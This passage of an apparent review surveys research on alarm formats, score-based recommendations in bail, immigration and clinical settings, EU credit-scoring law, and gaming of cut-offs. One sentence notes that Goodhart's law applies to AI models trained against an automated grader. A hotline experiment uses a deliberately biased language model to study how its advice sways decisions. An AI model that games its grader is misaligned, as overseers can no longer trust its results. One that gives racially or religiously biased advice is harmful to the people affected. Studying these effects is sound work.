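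We can estimate the errors from the response counts because students could not tell real signals from false ones within a stage. The binary alarm would have led to about 36 errors per 100 containers, the three-stage alarm to 23 and the four-stage alarm to 19. Misses would also have fallen, from about 14 to 10, but a study with roughly 15 people per group could easily fail to detect a difference of that size.

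The binary alarm was at a disadvantage because its cut-off was too low for the penalties. A container at the cut-off had only about a 7% chance of being faulty. That would suit a plant where a miss is about 13 times as bad as a false alarm, but students lost two points for either. They would have made 30 errors by ignoring the binary alarm completely, six fewer than they seem to have made by responding to some of its signals.

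An extra stage may also help by giving people a better cut-off for deciding when to respond. Students with the four-stage alarm answered all the red signals, most of the amber ones and almost none of the yellow ones. As Wiczorek and colleagues point out, the students may have been treating it as a binary alarm with the middle cut-off, between yellow and amber.

### A stricter yes-or-no alarm

Zirk and colleagues tested that explanation by adding a binary alarm that actually used the middle cut-off. They recruited 60 students for the same simulated plant, again with a d′ of 1.7 and faults in 30% of containers. They compared a lenient binary alarm, a strict binary alarm, a three-stage alarm and a four-stage alarm.

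The strict binary alarm gave the best results. Students who used it had a significantly higher joint d′ than any other group and missed significantly fewer faults. The four-stage alarm also led to a higher joint d′ than the lenient binary alarm, but the three-stage alarm did not. The difference in false alarms between the groups was just short of statistical significance.

Students with the strict alarm missed the fewest faults, even though that alarm was designed to leave seven or eight of the 30 faulty containers unflagged and the lenient alarm left only one. Students ignored many of the lenient alarm's signals and missed real faults as a result. Everyone with the strict alarm had identical counts of each kind of error, as would happen if they all obeyed every signal.

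Ten of the 14 students with the four-stage alarm simplified it by ignoring nearly all the lower warnings, and at least half answered nearly all the higher ones. So at least some of the benefit attributed to extra stages seems to come from a better-placed cut-off, which a designer could provide without adding stages.

The strict alarm's success depends on the penalties, though. If a false alarm lost operators 1 point and a miss lost them 13, obeying every strict alarm would lose 11 + 7 × 13 = 102 points per 100 containers, while obeying every lenient alarm would lose 39 + 13 = 52. The lenient alarm would still do better if operators answered more than about 85% of its signals. The students answered far fewer, but they might have answered more if misses had lost them more points. They also all faced the same penalties, so the experiment could not test how well a graded alarm serves operators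 who weigh misses and false alarms differently from one another.

Zirk and colleagues doubt that many designers would adopt an alarm that misses more faults, since designers could be held responsible for an accident it failed to flag. They consider a four-stage alarm a good compromise because it still flags weak signals but lets operators ignore the least reliable warnings. They suggest medicine may be an exception because a patient's condition often worsens gradually, so a stricter hospital alarm might sound later instead of not at all.

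Alarms with more than four stages may not improve decisions further. *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) compared alarms with three, four and five stages in an experiment with 48 people. Participants made a higher percentage of correct decisions with four or five stages than with three, but the results for four and five did not differ significantly. This fits the arithmetic of dividing a score into categories, where each additional category preserves less new information than the one before.

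### When operators can check for themselves

Most operators can check an alarm against other information. An earlier experiment with the simulated plant let half of the participants check a container before deciding, using a picture that showed for certain whether it was faulty. Among them, those with a binary alarm checked 92% of its signals, while those with a three-stage alarm checked 92% of the yellow warnings but only 37% of the red alarms. Both groups made equally few errors, but the three-stage group completed more orders, apparently because they spent less time checking.

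The advantage of graded alarms may depend on how easily people can check whether an alarm is correct. When Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey made checking harder in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, the graded alarm was no better than the binary one.

Wickens and Colcombe tested alarms in a cockpit task where pilots also had their own evidence throughout. Twelve student pilots kept a cursor on target with a joystick, as a substitute for flying, while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. Two-level and three-level alarms both helped them. The middle of the three levels marked aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, which were the hardest to judge. In the first experiment, the two-level alarm made ten misses and ten false alarms in 80 cases. A second experiment, with twelve other pilots,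 used a lower cut-off and produced four misses and 16 false alarms.

The three-level alarm did not improve detection in either experiment. In the first, the pilots' tracking error was about 7% higher with it than with the binary alarm. In the second, it made their detection less accurate when the tracking task was difficult. By contrast, participants in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) answered fewer signals with a likelihood alarm but were better at telling real signals from false ones, especially when they were busy.

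The middle level of the cockpit warning may partly explain this disagreement. It indicated that an aircraft would pass close to the three-mile limit, so it described a distance as much as a probability. The experiments were also small, so a real but modest benefit could have gone undetected.

Unlike the students at the chemical plant, the pilots did better when the alarm had a more lenient cut-off. Their d′ was 3.38, compared with 1.89 in the first experiment, and their tracking improved by about a tenth. One likely reason is that pilots who trust a silent alarm can stop watching the traffic display and concentrate on flying, whereas the students had nothing else to watch. False alarms were also less of a burden, since about 70% of the lenient cockpit alarms were real, compared with 43% at the plant. But Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain, and because each cut-off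 was tested on a different group of twelve pilots, differences between the groups may have contributed.

### Why a confidence rating adds so little

Graded alarms divide the system's evidence into a few stages. A system could instead report the strength of its evidence as a number, which preserves all of that information. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) studied this by asking participants to judge whether orange or blue dots were more common in a square of random dots. Before each image, an aid with a d′ of 3 gave an answer that was right 93% of the time.

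In one of the three experiments, participants saw only "orange" or "blue" from the aid. In the other two, the aid added a number, such as "Orange 2.14". The researchers told participants only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. Under the researchers' statistical model, with the two colours equally likely, 2.14 means odds of about 600 to 1 in favour of orange, while 0.20 means odds of less than 2 to 1.

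The number made no detectable difference. The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments with the number, and by 0.55 in the one without it. The results from all three experiments, which included 108 people in the analysis, imply the following averages.

| | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|
| Participants alone | 2.2 |
| Participants with the aid | 2.7 |
| The aid alone | 3.0 |
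| Best possible use of the aid's yes-or-no answer | 3.4 |
| Best possible use of the aid's number | 3.7 |

Participants would have done better by copying the aid's answer every time. The table also shows that perfect use of the aid's number would have raised d′ only about 0.3 above the best result possible with the answer alone. Participants fell 0.7 short of the best result possible with the answer alone.

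The main problem seems to be that participants gave the aid's answer too little weight. If an aid that is right 93% of the time answers "orange", its answer favours orange by about 13 to 1, so a participant should reject it only when the image favours blue by more than that. Participants moved their cut-offs in the right direction after the aid answered, but only about half as far as they should have. They behaved roughly as if the aid were right just under 80% of the time.

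Bartlett and McCarley suspect that participants ignored the aid's number to save effort. To combine the evidence perfectly, participants would have had to know how reliable their own impressions and the aid were, know what the aid's numbers meant, and calculate a weighted average for each image. But the researchers do not think the difficulty of finding the right weights explains the result, because weighting both sources equally would have worked almost as well. Participants could also have followed a much simpler rule, accepting the aid's answer when its number was high and otherwise trusting their own eyes.

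Participants might have used the number if they had understood it, so Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tried other formats in three further experiments with a 93% reliable aid. Participants saw the strength of the evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a verbal expression of confidence, or words combined with a visual scale. The likelihood ratio states directly how strongly the evidence favours one colour, so participants didn't have to guess what the scale meant. Performance was similar in every format and still far below the best possible.

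These results are compatible with the chemical plant experiments. Students in those experiments had only the alarm, so using its stages took little effort, and the red and yellow signals differed greatly in how often they indicated a real problem. The people sorting images could also use their own impressions, and the aid's answer was usually right. A grade seems to help more when the operator has no other evidence and the yes-or-no alarm is often wrong.

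People may also find it harder to combine their judgment with a machine's than with another person's. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that people working with an automated aid used the available evidence much less efficiently than pairs of people did.

### Does the best format depend on reliability?

Giving a poor aid too little weight does little harm, since it should get little weight anyway. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* reports an experiment with aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's decisions and the 60% aid did not. But people came close to the best result possible with the 60% aid, and fell far short of the best result possible with the other two.

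A larger experiment, *Leaving money on the table* (2025), found the same pattern in 127 people. They used an aid least efficiently when it was most reliable and when their own task was hardest, which is when it could have helped them most. It did not compare graded and binary outputs, but it suggests that a better model won't automatically lead to much better decisions, even if its output is clear.

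Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared binary and graded warnings using simulated baggage checks at a subway station. The AI aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Its binary version showed "Danger" or "Safe", and its graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. Participants could inspect each X-ray image for up to nine seconds, and 30% of the bags contained a forbidden item.

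Participants did significantly better with the binary version when the aid was 90% reliable, but the two versions did not differ significantly with the 70% and 80% aids. With the graded version of the 90% aid, participants' average d′ was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the aid alone. Zhou estimated that most participants had a d′ of roughly 2 without help.

Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable systems and binary alarms for more reliable ones. The results for the 90% aid support the advice on binary alarms, but the support for graded alarms comes mainly from participants' preferences. In interviews, those with the 70% aid said they wanted more information, even if it took longer to use, but their decisions were not measurably better with it.

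The study also analysed only 18 graduate students, six at each level of reliability, and none were professional screeners. The result for the 90% aid is hard to explain, because participants could have treated "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe" and had the same information as in the binary version. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused stress and confusion, but only 16 of every 100 bags received one. In a group of six, one or two people who misunderstood the messages could have lowered the average considerably.

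## Does a recommendation change decisions beyond the score behind it?

A judge who already knows that a defendant is "moderate risk" learns nothing more about the defendant from a recommendation to release everyone at that level. If the recommendation still changes the judge's decision, the estimate of risk can't be the reason. This is hard to test because agencies usually introduce a score and a recommendation at the same time, but Kentucky introduced them separately.

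### Kentucky's bail recommendations

After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer phones a judge, who sets bail within a few minutes. From March 2011 to June 2013, officers scored defendants from 0 to 24 using the same twelve yes-or-no questions, mostly about their criminal record. They told the judge only the defendant's risk level, which was low for 0–5 points, moderate for 6–13 and high for 14 or more.

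In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the scoring unchanged. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses about 131,000 bail decisions to measure the recommendation's effect.

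The legislature was asking for a large change. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. To match that rate, the release recommendation would have had to apply only to scores up to 3 points, instead of up to 13.

Albright's first method, *differences in differences*, compares the change among defendants who got the recommendation with the change among those who didn't. Anything that affected both groups equally cancels out. The share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points more in the low and moderate groups than in the high group, an increase of about 50% relative to the earlier share of 31%.

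The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Albright found no sign that they were diverging before the law, but had less than three months of earlier data. The law also required police to stop arresting people for many minor offences, which could have changed who came before the judges, so Albright excluded those offences.

The second method, *differences in discontinuities*, uses only cases near the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points is about as risky as one with 14, but only the first gets the recommendation. After the law took effect, the rate of release without money bail was 12.7 percentage points higher just below the cut-off than just above it. The recommendation doesn't explain all of that gap, because defendants with 13 points also had the milder label and were less likely to have a felony conviction. Those differences existed before the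 law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves an effect of 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants with 14 points who avoided money bail.

### Separating the recommendation from the label

With both methods, some of the measured effect may come from the risk level rather than the recommendation. Officers could choose whether to mention the level before the law but had to afterwards, so some judges may have started using it at the same time as they started getting the recommendation. Albright estimates how often this happened from the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't.

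| Gap in release without money bail, in percentage points | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low versus moderate (only the label differs) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Moderate versus high (the recommendation also differs after the law) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

If judges had always used the levels, the first gap should have been the same in both periods. It was 80% as large before the law, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. In the other 20%, the label was new, so the 6.2 points include a fifth of the label's effect. That effect is at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8 = 8.1 points at the upper cut-off. The recommendation's own effect is therefore between 6.2 − 0.2 × 8.1 = 4.6 points and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30–40%.

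This range doesn't allow for sampling error, and the 80% depends on the short period before the law. If judges had used the levels in only half of the earlier cases, the same calculation would put the bottom of the range at about zero.

Albright's other check avoids this calculation. It uses defendants with a score of 0 and only misdemeanour charges, about 7% of cases. Judges could easily tell that these people were low risk, so the label would have given them almost no new information. Yet the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

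### Information or blame?

Albright considers two explanations for the effect. The first is that a recommendation informs judges about risk, but then it should have had no effect on judges who already knew the risk level. The second is that it shifts blame. Releasing someone who then commits a crime looks like a mistake, while nobody can find out whether a person who was detained would have offended. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the legislature.

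Under the expected-cost rule, a recommendation could change a judge's decision by reducing the blame the judge expects, even if the estimate of risk stays the same. Suppose a judge considers the blame for a released defendant's crime four times as bad as detaining someone needlessly. The judge will then release defendants whose risk is below 20%. If the recommendation halves the blame, this cut-off rises to 33%, and the judge also releases defendants whose risk is between 20% and 33%.

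Anecdotes support this explanation. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. Albright also quotes a school therapist who was uneasy about ignoring a tool's warning: "you're just going to let them go?"

The Kentucky data are better evidence against the first explanation than for the second. The recommendation also gave judges a default, required a reason for departing from it and showed them what the legislature wanted. A judge who followed it out of respect for the legislature would look the same in the data as one who feared blame. Comparing judges under more and less public scrutiny would test the second explanation more directly.

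McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, work out what happens if people pay an extra personal cost when they reject a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. This cost could be an audit, a lawsuit or simply regret. After a recommendation to detain, the judge's cut-off becomes

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss + extra cost).

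If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a miss, and the extra penalty is also 4, the cut-off falls from 20% to 11%. In the earlier invented example, 200 people had a score of 0.35, but the judge could also find out who had a steady job. The 92 who did had a risk of 15%. Without the extra penalty, the judge would release those 92 and detain the rest, for a total penalty of 108 with misses weighted four to one. With the extra penalty, the judge still knows who has a job but detains all 200, because 15% is above the new cut-off, and the total rises to 130.

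McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this extra penalty never improves decisions by the designer's standards, and that it can make giving a recommendation worse than giving none. This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, which assumes that receiving information doesn't change the penalties for each decision.

One remedy is to recommend the safe action less often, if that is the advice people are most afraid to reject. The best recommendation may therefore differ from the action the tool would take if it made the decision itself. Another remedy is to give a neutral "don't know" when the tool's prediction is uncertain, provided that nobody is blamed for the decision that follows.

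Showing only the score may still distort decisions, because people can infer a recommendation from it. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, an inferred recommendation has the same effect as an explicit one. They show that withholding scores near the cut-off can then improve decisions, even though it removes information.

The model fits a recommendation to detain better than Kentucky's recommendation to release. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that a judge who wrongly detains someone is unlikely to be found out, so rejecting advice to release carries little extra risk. If blame explains the Kentucky result, the recommendation probably worked by reducing the blame judges could face for following it, rather than by increasing the blame for rejecting it.

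The main model also assumes that the designer and the decision maker otherwise agree about how bad each error is. Kentucky's legislature apparently wanted judges to be more lenient. By its standards, judges who followed the recommendation more closely may have made better decisions, even if they ignored some of what they knew about the defendant.

### When a tool stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk-assessment tool to help decide whether to detain immigrants. Until June 2017, the tool could recommend release, recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release option. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compares decisions shortly before and after the change and finds that releases fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%.

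Before the change, officers had rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. Afterwards, the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases, but officers rejected those recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release. Hausman suggests that officers' lack of independence may explain why they so rarely rejected detention recommendations. Either fear of blame or ordinary obedience to managers would produce a similar pattern.

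The study can't show how much of the fall came from the missing recommendation, because ICE also changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time and made it refer two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors. An officer who detained more people could have been responding to any of these changes. The study does show that an agency can change detention policy by changing its software, without announcing a new policy.

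### The same advice in different words

Experiments can keep the AI's assessment the same and change only its wording. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts responded to eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were supposed to call the police only if the man might become violent.

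Some participants got no advice. For others, a language model either recommended calling the police or flagged a risk of violence. The recommendation and the flag came from the same model output, so they contained the same information. The researchers also made a biased version of the model, which suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men.

The table shows how strongly people followed each kind of advice. A value of 2 means the odds of calling the police doubled when the model suggested it, and a value of 1 means the suggestion had no effect.

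| | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |

Of the four odds ratios for flags, only the one for clinicians with the unbiased model differed significantly from 1. People who got no advice showed no detectable racial or religious bias. When clinicians got biased recommendations, their odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and also about 1.5 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. With biased flags, neither difference was detectable.

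Liability probably doesn't explain the difference, because the calls were fictitious and nobody could be sued. Participants may have felt they needed a better reason to reject an explicit instruction than to ignore a flag. But the flags protected people from bad advice largely by having little influence. Non-experts seem to have ignored even the unbiased model's flags, so they might have ignored flags from a very accurate model too. Adam and colleagues measured whether people followed the advice, not whether their decisions were correct.

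*Owning Decisions* points out that descriptive tools such as these flags leave the choice of action to a person, but that their information can still favour some goals and values over others.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured whether decisions were correct. They gave 35 doctors and other medical providers 12 simulated cases of injured children, with limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Participants got no AI support, an AI summary of the patient's information, or the summary followed by a recommendation that was occasionally wrong.

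Participants made more correct decisions with the summary and recommendation than with no support. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but the difference between the summary alone and the summary with a recommendation was not significant either. The experiment therefore supports giving the summary and recommendation together, but does not show that the recommendation adds anything to the summary. Providers disagreed about the recommendations. Some valued them as a second opinion on a choice they had already made, but others found them too simple and worried about being swayed.

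A larger experiment tested advice that was often poor. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Across 6,928 past patients, the AI had done better than the doctors who treated them, but not in complex cases, which were the only ones the experiment used. The AI offered either one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice in advance.

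| AI's advice | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed it | Physicians' actual optimal choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.1% |
| Recommended treatment | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Options to consider | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 43.2% | 42.9% |

Physicians who got a single recommendation made significantly better decisions than those who were told which options to avoid. No format led to significantly better decisions than no advice, although the recommendation came close.

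Physicians often improved on a poor recommendation by choosing a similar treatment, such as the next higher or lower dose, which Sivaraman and colleagues call "advice adaptation". When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% chose a neighbouring treatment, compared with 25.5% without advice, though that increase was not significant on its own. When the recommendation was good, the share fell from 48.7% without advice to 21.3% with it, so physicians seem to have had some sense of when to change the advice. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, an earlier study of sepsis decisions by some of the same researchers, also found that AI information affected how physicians reasoned, as well as whether they accepted its advice.

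The recommendation still misled some physicians. Physicians chose the exact treatment recommended in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. Listing treatments to avoid could also do harm. When the list wrongly included good treatments, the share of physicians choosing a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

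A few physicians, most of them in the group given a single recommendation, wrote that the AI had made them think harder. One "felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". So the fear of being judged, which could lead a judge to follow poor advice, may lead a physician to examine such advice more carefully.

These results don't contradict those of Adam and colleagues. The hotline participants had only two choices, so they could accept or reject the AI's advice but not adjust it. The sepsis formats also differed in the information they contained, whereas the hotline's recommendations and flags contained the same information. Neither experiment compared a recommendation with a numeric score.

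### When a score counts as a decision

European courts have had to decide whether a company that supplies only a score is making a decision. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect people. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sells the result to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% but would not reveal how it weighted her data. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

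In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The judges also wanted to close a gap in the law. If the law treated only the bank as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it. Calculating a score that counts as a decision is now lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. The law also requires safeguards, such as the right to human intervention and the right to contest the decision.

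Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a verdict depends on how people use it. SCHUFA's output was a precise number, but a bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off treats it as a verdict. In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot points out that the same score could count as a decision at one bank and not at another. The agency has to know which rules apply before it knows how its customers will use the score. Genicot suggests treating all credit scores as decisions, and notes that American law already requires credit agencies to disclose scores regardless of how they are later used.

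German courts have since had to work out how strongly a company must rely on a score. In October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, sent four SCHUFA cases back to a court in Dresden, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, reports that people can demand details of the calculation if the score was decisive for the company's decision about their contract. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, explains that the judges rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of trade secrecy and found that six appeal courts had demanded too much proof from consumers. SCHUFA is replacing the scoring model at issue, but Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, warns against dismissing the rulings as outdated for that reason.

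The underlying rule may change too. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised a European Commission proposal that would move away from the general ban on automated decisions and make such decisions easier.

Although EU law doesn't cover the American cases, they show how the "draws strongly" test might work. Kentucky's judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the state advised against it, so few people would call that recommendation a decision. ICE officers almost never rejected advice to detain, so that recommendation seems much closer to a decision, even though an officer made the final choice.

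However, as with New York's probation officers, a low override rate may mean that people agree with the tool. To tell whether officers depend on the tool or agree with it, a court would need to know what an officer would have done with the same file but a different score.

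## How are cut-offs gamed, and does a continuous score prevent it?

The more closely decisions follow a score, the more people can gain by changing it. Where a cut-off decides who gets something, a small change in score can greatly benefit people near the cut-off but doesn't help anyone else. In Colombia, for example, city families could get subsidised health insurance only if their poverty score was 47 or lower. A family at 48 could gain the whole subsidy by lowering its score one point, while a family at 90 would gain nothing even by lowering its score to 60.

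### A model of gaming

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes gaming as a contest between two players. "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. "Contestant" reads the rule and may then change the facts it uses, at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so a person facing rejection will change the facts only if the cheapest way to get accepted costs less than 2. People the rule already accepts change nothing, and neither do people too far from the cut-off. Jury wants its decisions to be right about people as they were before any changes.

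Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. But parents who hear of this can fill an attic with unread books, and the number then stops predicting much. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful when people make it their goal. The law applies equally to AI models that developers train against an automated grader.

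Jury can allow for gaming by moving the cut-off. Suppose that children from homes with at least 100 books will do well, and that any parent would buy up to 50 books to get a place. If the school sets the cut-off at 100 books, families with 50 to 99 will buy enough to qualify. If it raises the cut-off to 150, those families give up, and families with 100 to 149 books buy enough to reach it. The school now admits exactly the children who will do well, but some of their parents have had to spend money on books just to qualify.

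This works only if the school knows how much gaming costs and the cost is similar for everyone. If rich parents would buy 100 books and poor parents none, a cut-off of 150 admits a rich child from a home with 50 books and rejects a poor child from a home with 120. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to design a rule when costs have a simple structure, like the price of books. They also proved that, for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

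Designers may not need to know exactly how hard gaming is. In a test on spam from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when they had misjudged how hard gaming was and spammers did little of it. Designers can also measure the difficulty. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, where many lenders judge borrowers by how they use their phones. The researchers built an app that judged people similarly to decide who got cash payments. They estimated how hard each habit was to change and used those estimates to design rules to withstand gaming.

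In the model only one kind of player games the cut-off, but in practice three kinds of people can. The person assessed can change the facts or lie about them. A front-line assessor, such as a teacher, inspector or doctor, can change the record instead of the facts, which is usually easier. The agency that runs the tool can change the formula or the cut-off, as US immigration officials did when they removed the option to recommend release. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) gives a milder example from Louisville, where restaurants needed 93 points for an A. The city lowered the cut-off to 90 in January 2011 and to 85 that September, so more restaurants could get an A without becoming any cleaner.

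### Colombia's poverty index

In the 1990s, Colombia's government began using a survey of poor households to decide who qualified for social programmes. Municipal officials sent interviewers door to door, and a computer program turned each family's answers about housing, utilities, education and household members into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million city residents from 1994 to 2003.

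Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Starting in 1998, far fewer families scored just above 47 points than at or just below it, and the gap grew in later years. Such an unnatural pile of cases on the favourable side of a cut-off is called *bunching*.

A *density test* detects bunching by comparing the number of cases on each side of the cut-off. Nothing about poverty changes abruptly at 47 points, so honest scoring should put almost as many families just above 47 as just below it. Without needing to know any family's true score, the analyst fits one curve to the counts below the cut-off and another to the counts above, then measures the gap between the curves at the cut-off. A gap too large to be chance suggests that someone moved families across the cut-off.

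A gap can also have an innocent cause, such as a formula that produces some scores more often than others. To check for this, Camacho and Conover calculated the same score from national household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, which did not affect anyone's benefits, so nobody had a reason to cheat. They found no gap in the surveys and no clear gap in the official records before 1998.

To find out how the cheating worked, Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. The results usually matched the official scores, so most cheats must have changed the answers rather than the total. They then looked for municipalities where an unusually large share of the families interviewed in one month had almost identical answers. They flagged about 415,000 people, of whom 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. Interviewers had recorded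 91% of the flagged people after 1997.

One municipality claimed to have interviewed about 45,000 people on a single day. They came from different neighbourhoods but all scored 31, and they gave the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. A density test at the cut-off of 47 would not have caught this, because someone who can invent every answer doesn't need to keep the score just below the cut-off. Bunching is therefore better evidence that cheating happened than of how much cheating there was.

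The 45,000 records also had the same supervisor and data-entry clerk, which suggests that officials were cheating rather than families, though there were also stories of families hiding possessions or borrowing children for the interview. Elections probably gave officials a motive. The gap at 47 tended to be larger where the previous race for mayor had been close, and there was weaker evidence that it was smaller where more people read newspapers. Before officials knew the formula, some had courted voters by holding more interviews around elections, at a time when many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify.

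### Teachers and inspectors

New York's high school exit exams are a clearer case of assessors changing results, because the students could hardly have changed the results themselves. Teachers marked the exams at their own schools, and only the markers had the chart that converts raw marks into a score out of 100. Students needed 65 in each of five core subjects for a standard diploma. Andrews (2016), writing for Stanford's school of education, reports that students were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

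In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimated how many scores teachers had raised. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of exams at each score away from the cut-offs and used it to predict how many there should be at each score near the cut-offs. The number of exams missing just below each cut-off roughly matched the number of extra exams at or just above it, as one would expect if teachers had raised failing scores to the cut-off or slightly higher. Between 2004 and 2010, teachers raised about 6% of all core exam scores, and 44% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short.

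Dee and colleagues found little sign that teachers raised scores because of school ratings or performance pay, and think the teachers mainly wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. A raised score increased a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. But it reduced the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10 points, apparently because some students moved on without learning the basics.

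Bunching is harder to interpret when the people assessed can also respond to the cut-off. New York City's inspectors give restaurants points for violations. Since July 2010, restaurants have had to display a letter grade based on the total, with an A for 13 points or fewer. Ho compares the number of inspections on either side of that cut-off.

| | Inspections scoring 13 | Inspections scoring 14 |
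|---|---|---|
| Before letter grades | 1,424 | 1,784 |
| After letter grades | 3,923 | 1,416 |

Inspectors may have started to overlook a final violation. Restaurants may also have cleaned up just enough to get an A, which would be a small success for the policy. Some scores may also have fallen on appeal, since the city seems to have overwritten the original score when an appeal succeeded. Ho notes that average scores, if anything, got worse over the period, so the extra A grades don't reflect a general improvement in hygiene.

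Los Angeles County provides better evidence about inspectors. Restaurants there start with 100 points and need 90 for an A. For some violations, inspectors deduct either 2 or 4 points, depending on how severe they consider the violation. *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* (Makofske, 2025) finds that inspectors under-reported severity when the larger deduction would have lowered a restaurant's grade.

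In 2017, the county responded to the bunching at 90 by deducting 3 extra points for more than one 4-point violation. A restaurant with two such violations and no others used to score 92 and get an A. Under the new rule it scores 89 and gets a B, unless the inspector records one of them as a 2-point violation, which raises the score to 94. When the grade depended on this choice under the new rule, inspectors became 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction. The inspectors who responded most to the grade seem to have been generally stricter than their colleagues, so the county could lose some of its most reliable inspectors if it dismissed everyone who let the grade affect their scoring.

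Makofske (2020) argues in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption* that displaying only the letter grade gives a stronger incentive to manipulate scores than displaying the number. If the number were posted, customers could see that 89 and 90 are nearly the same.

### Intensive care and the liver waiting list

In March 2002, the United States began allocating livers for transplant by a continuous score instead of broad classes. Under the old system, patients in intensive care ranked ahead of those who were not, and waiting time often decided the order within a class. *Update on Organ Allocation and Liver Transplantation* (Sandhu and Goldberg, 2025) reports that some hospitals set up intensive care units solely to get livers sooner. Doctors also put some patients on the list too early so that they would build up waiting time. At the University of Illinois, patients who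 were officially in intensive care reportedly spent weekends at home, and one was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. Medicare fined the university $2 million.

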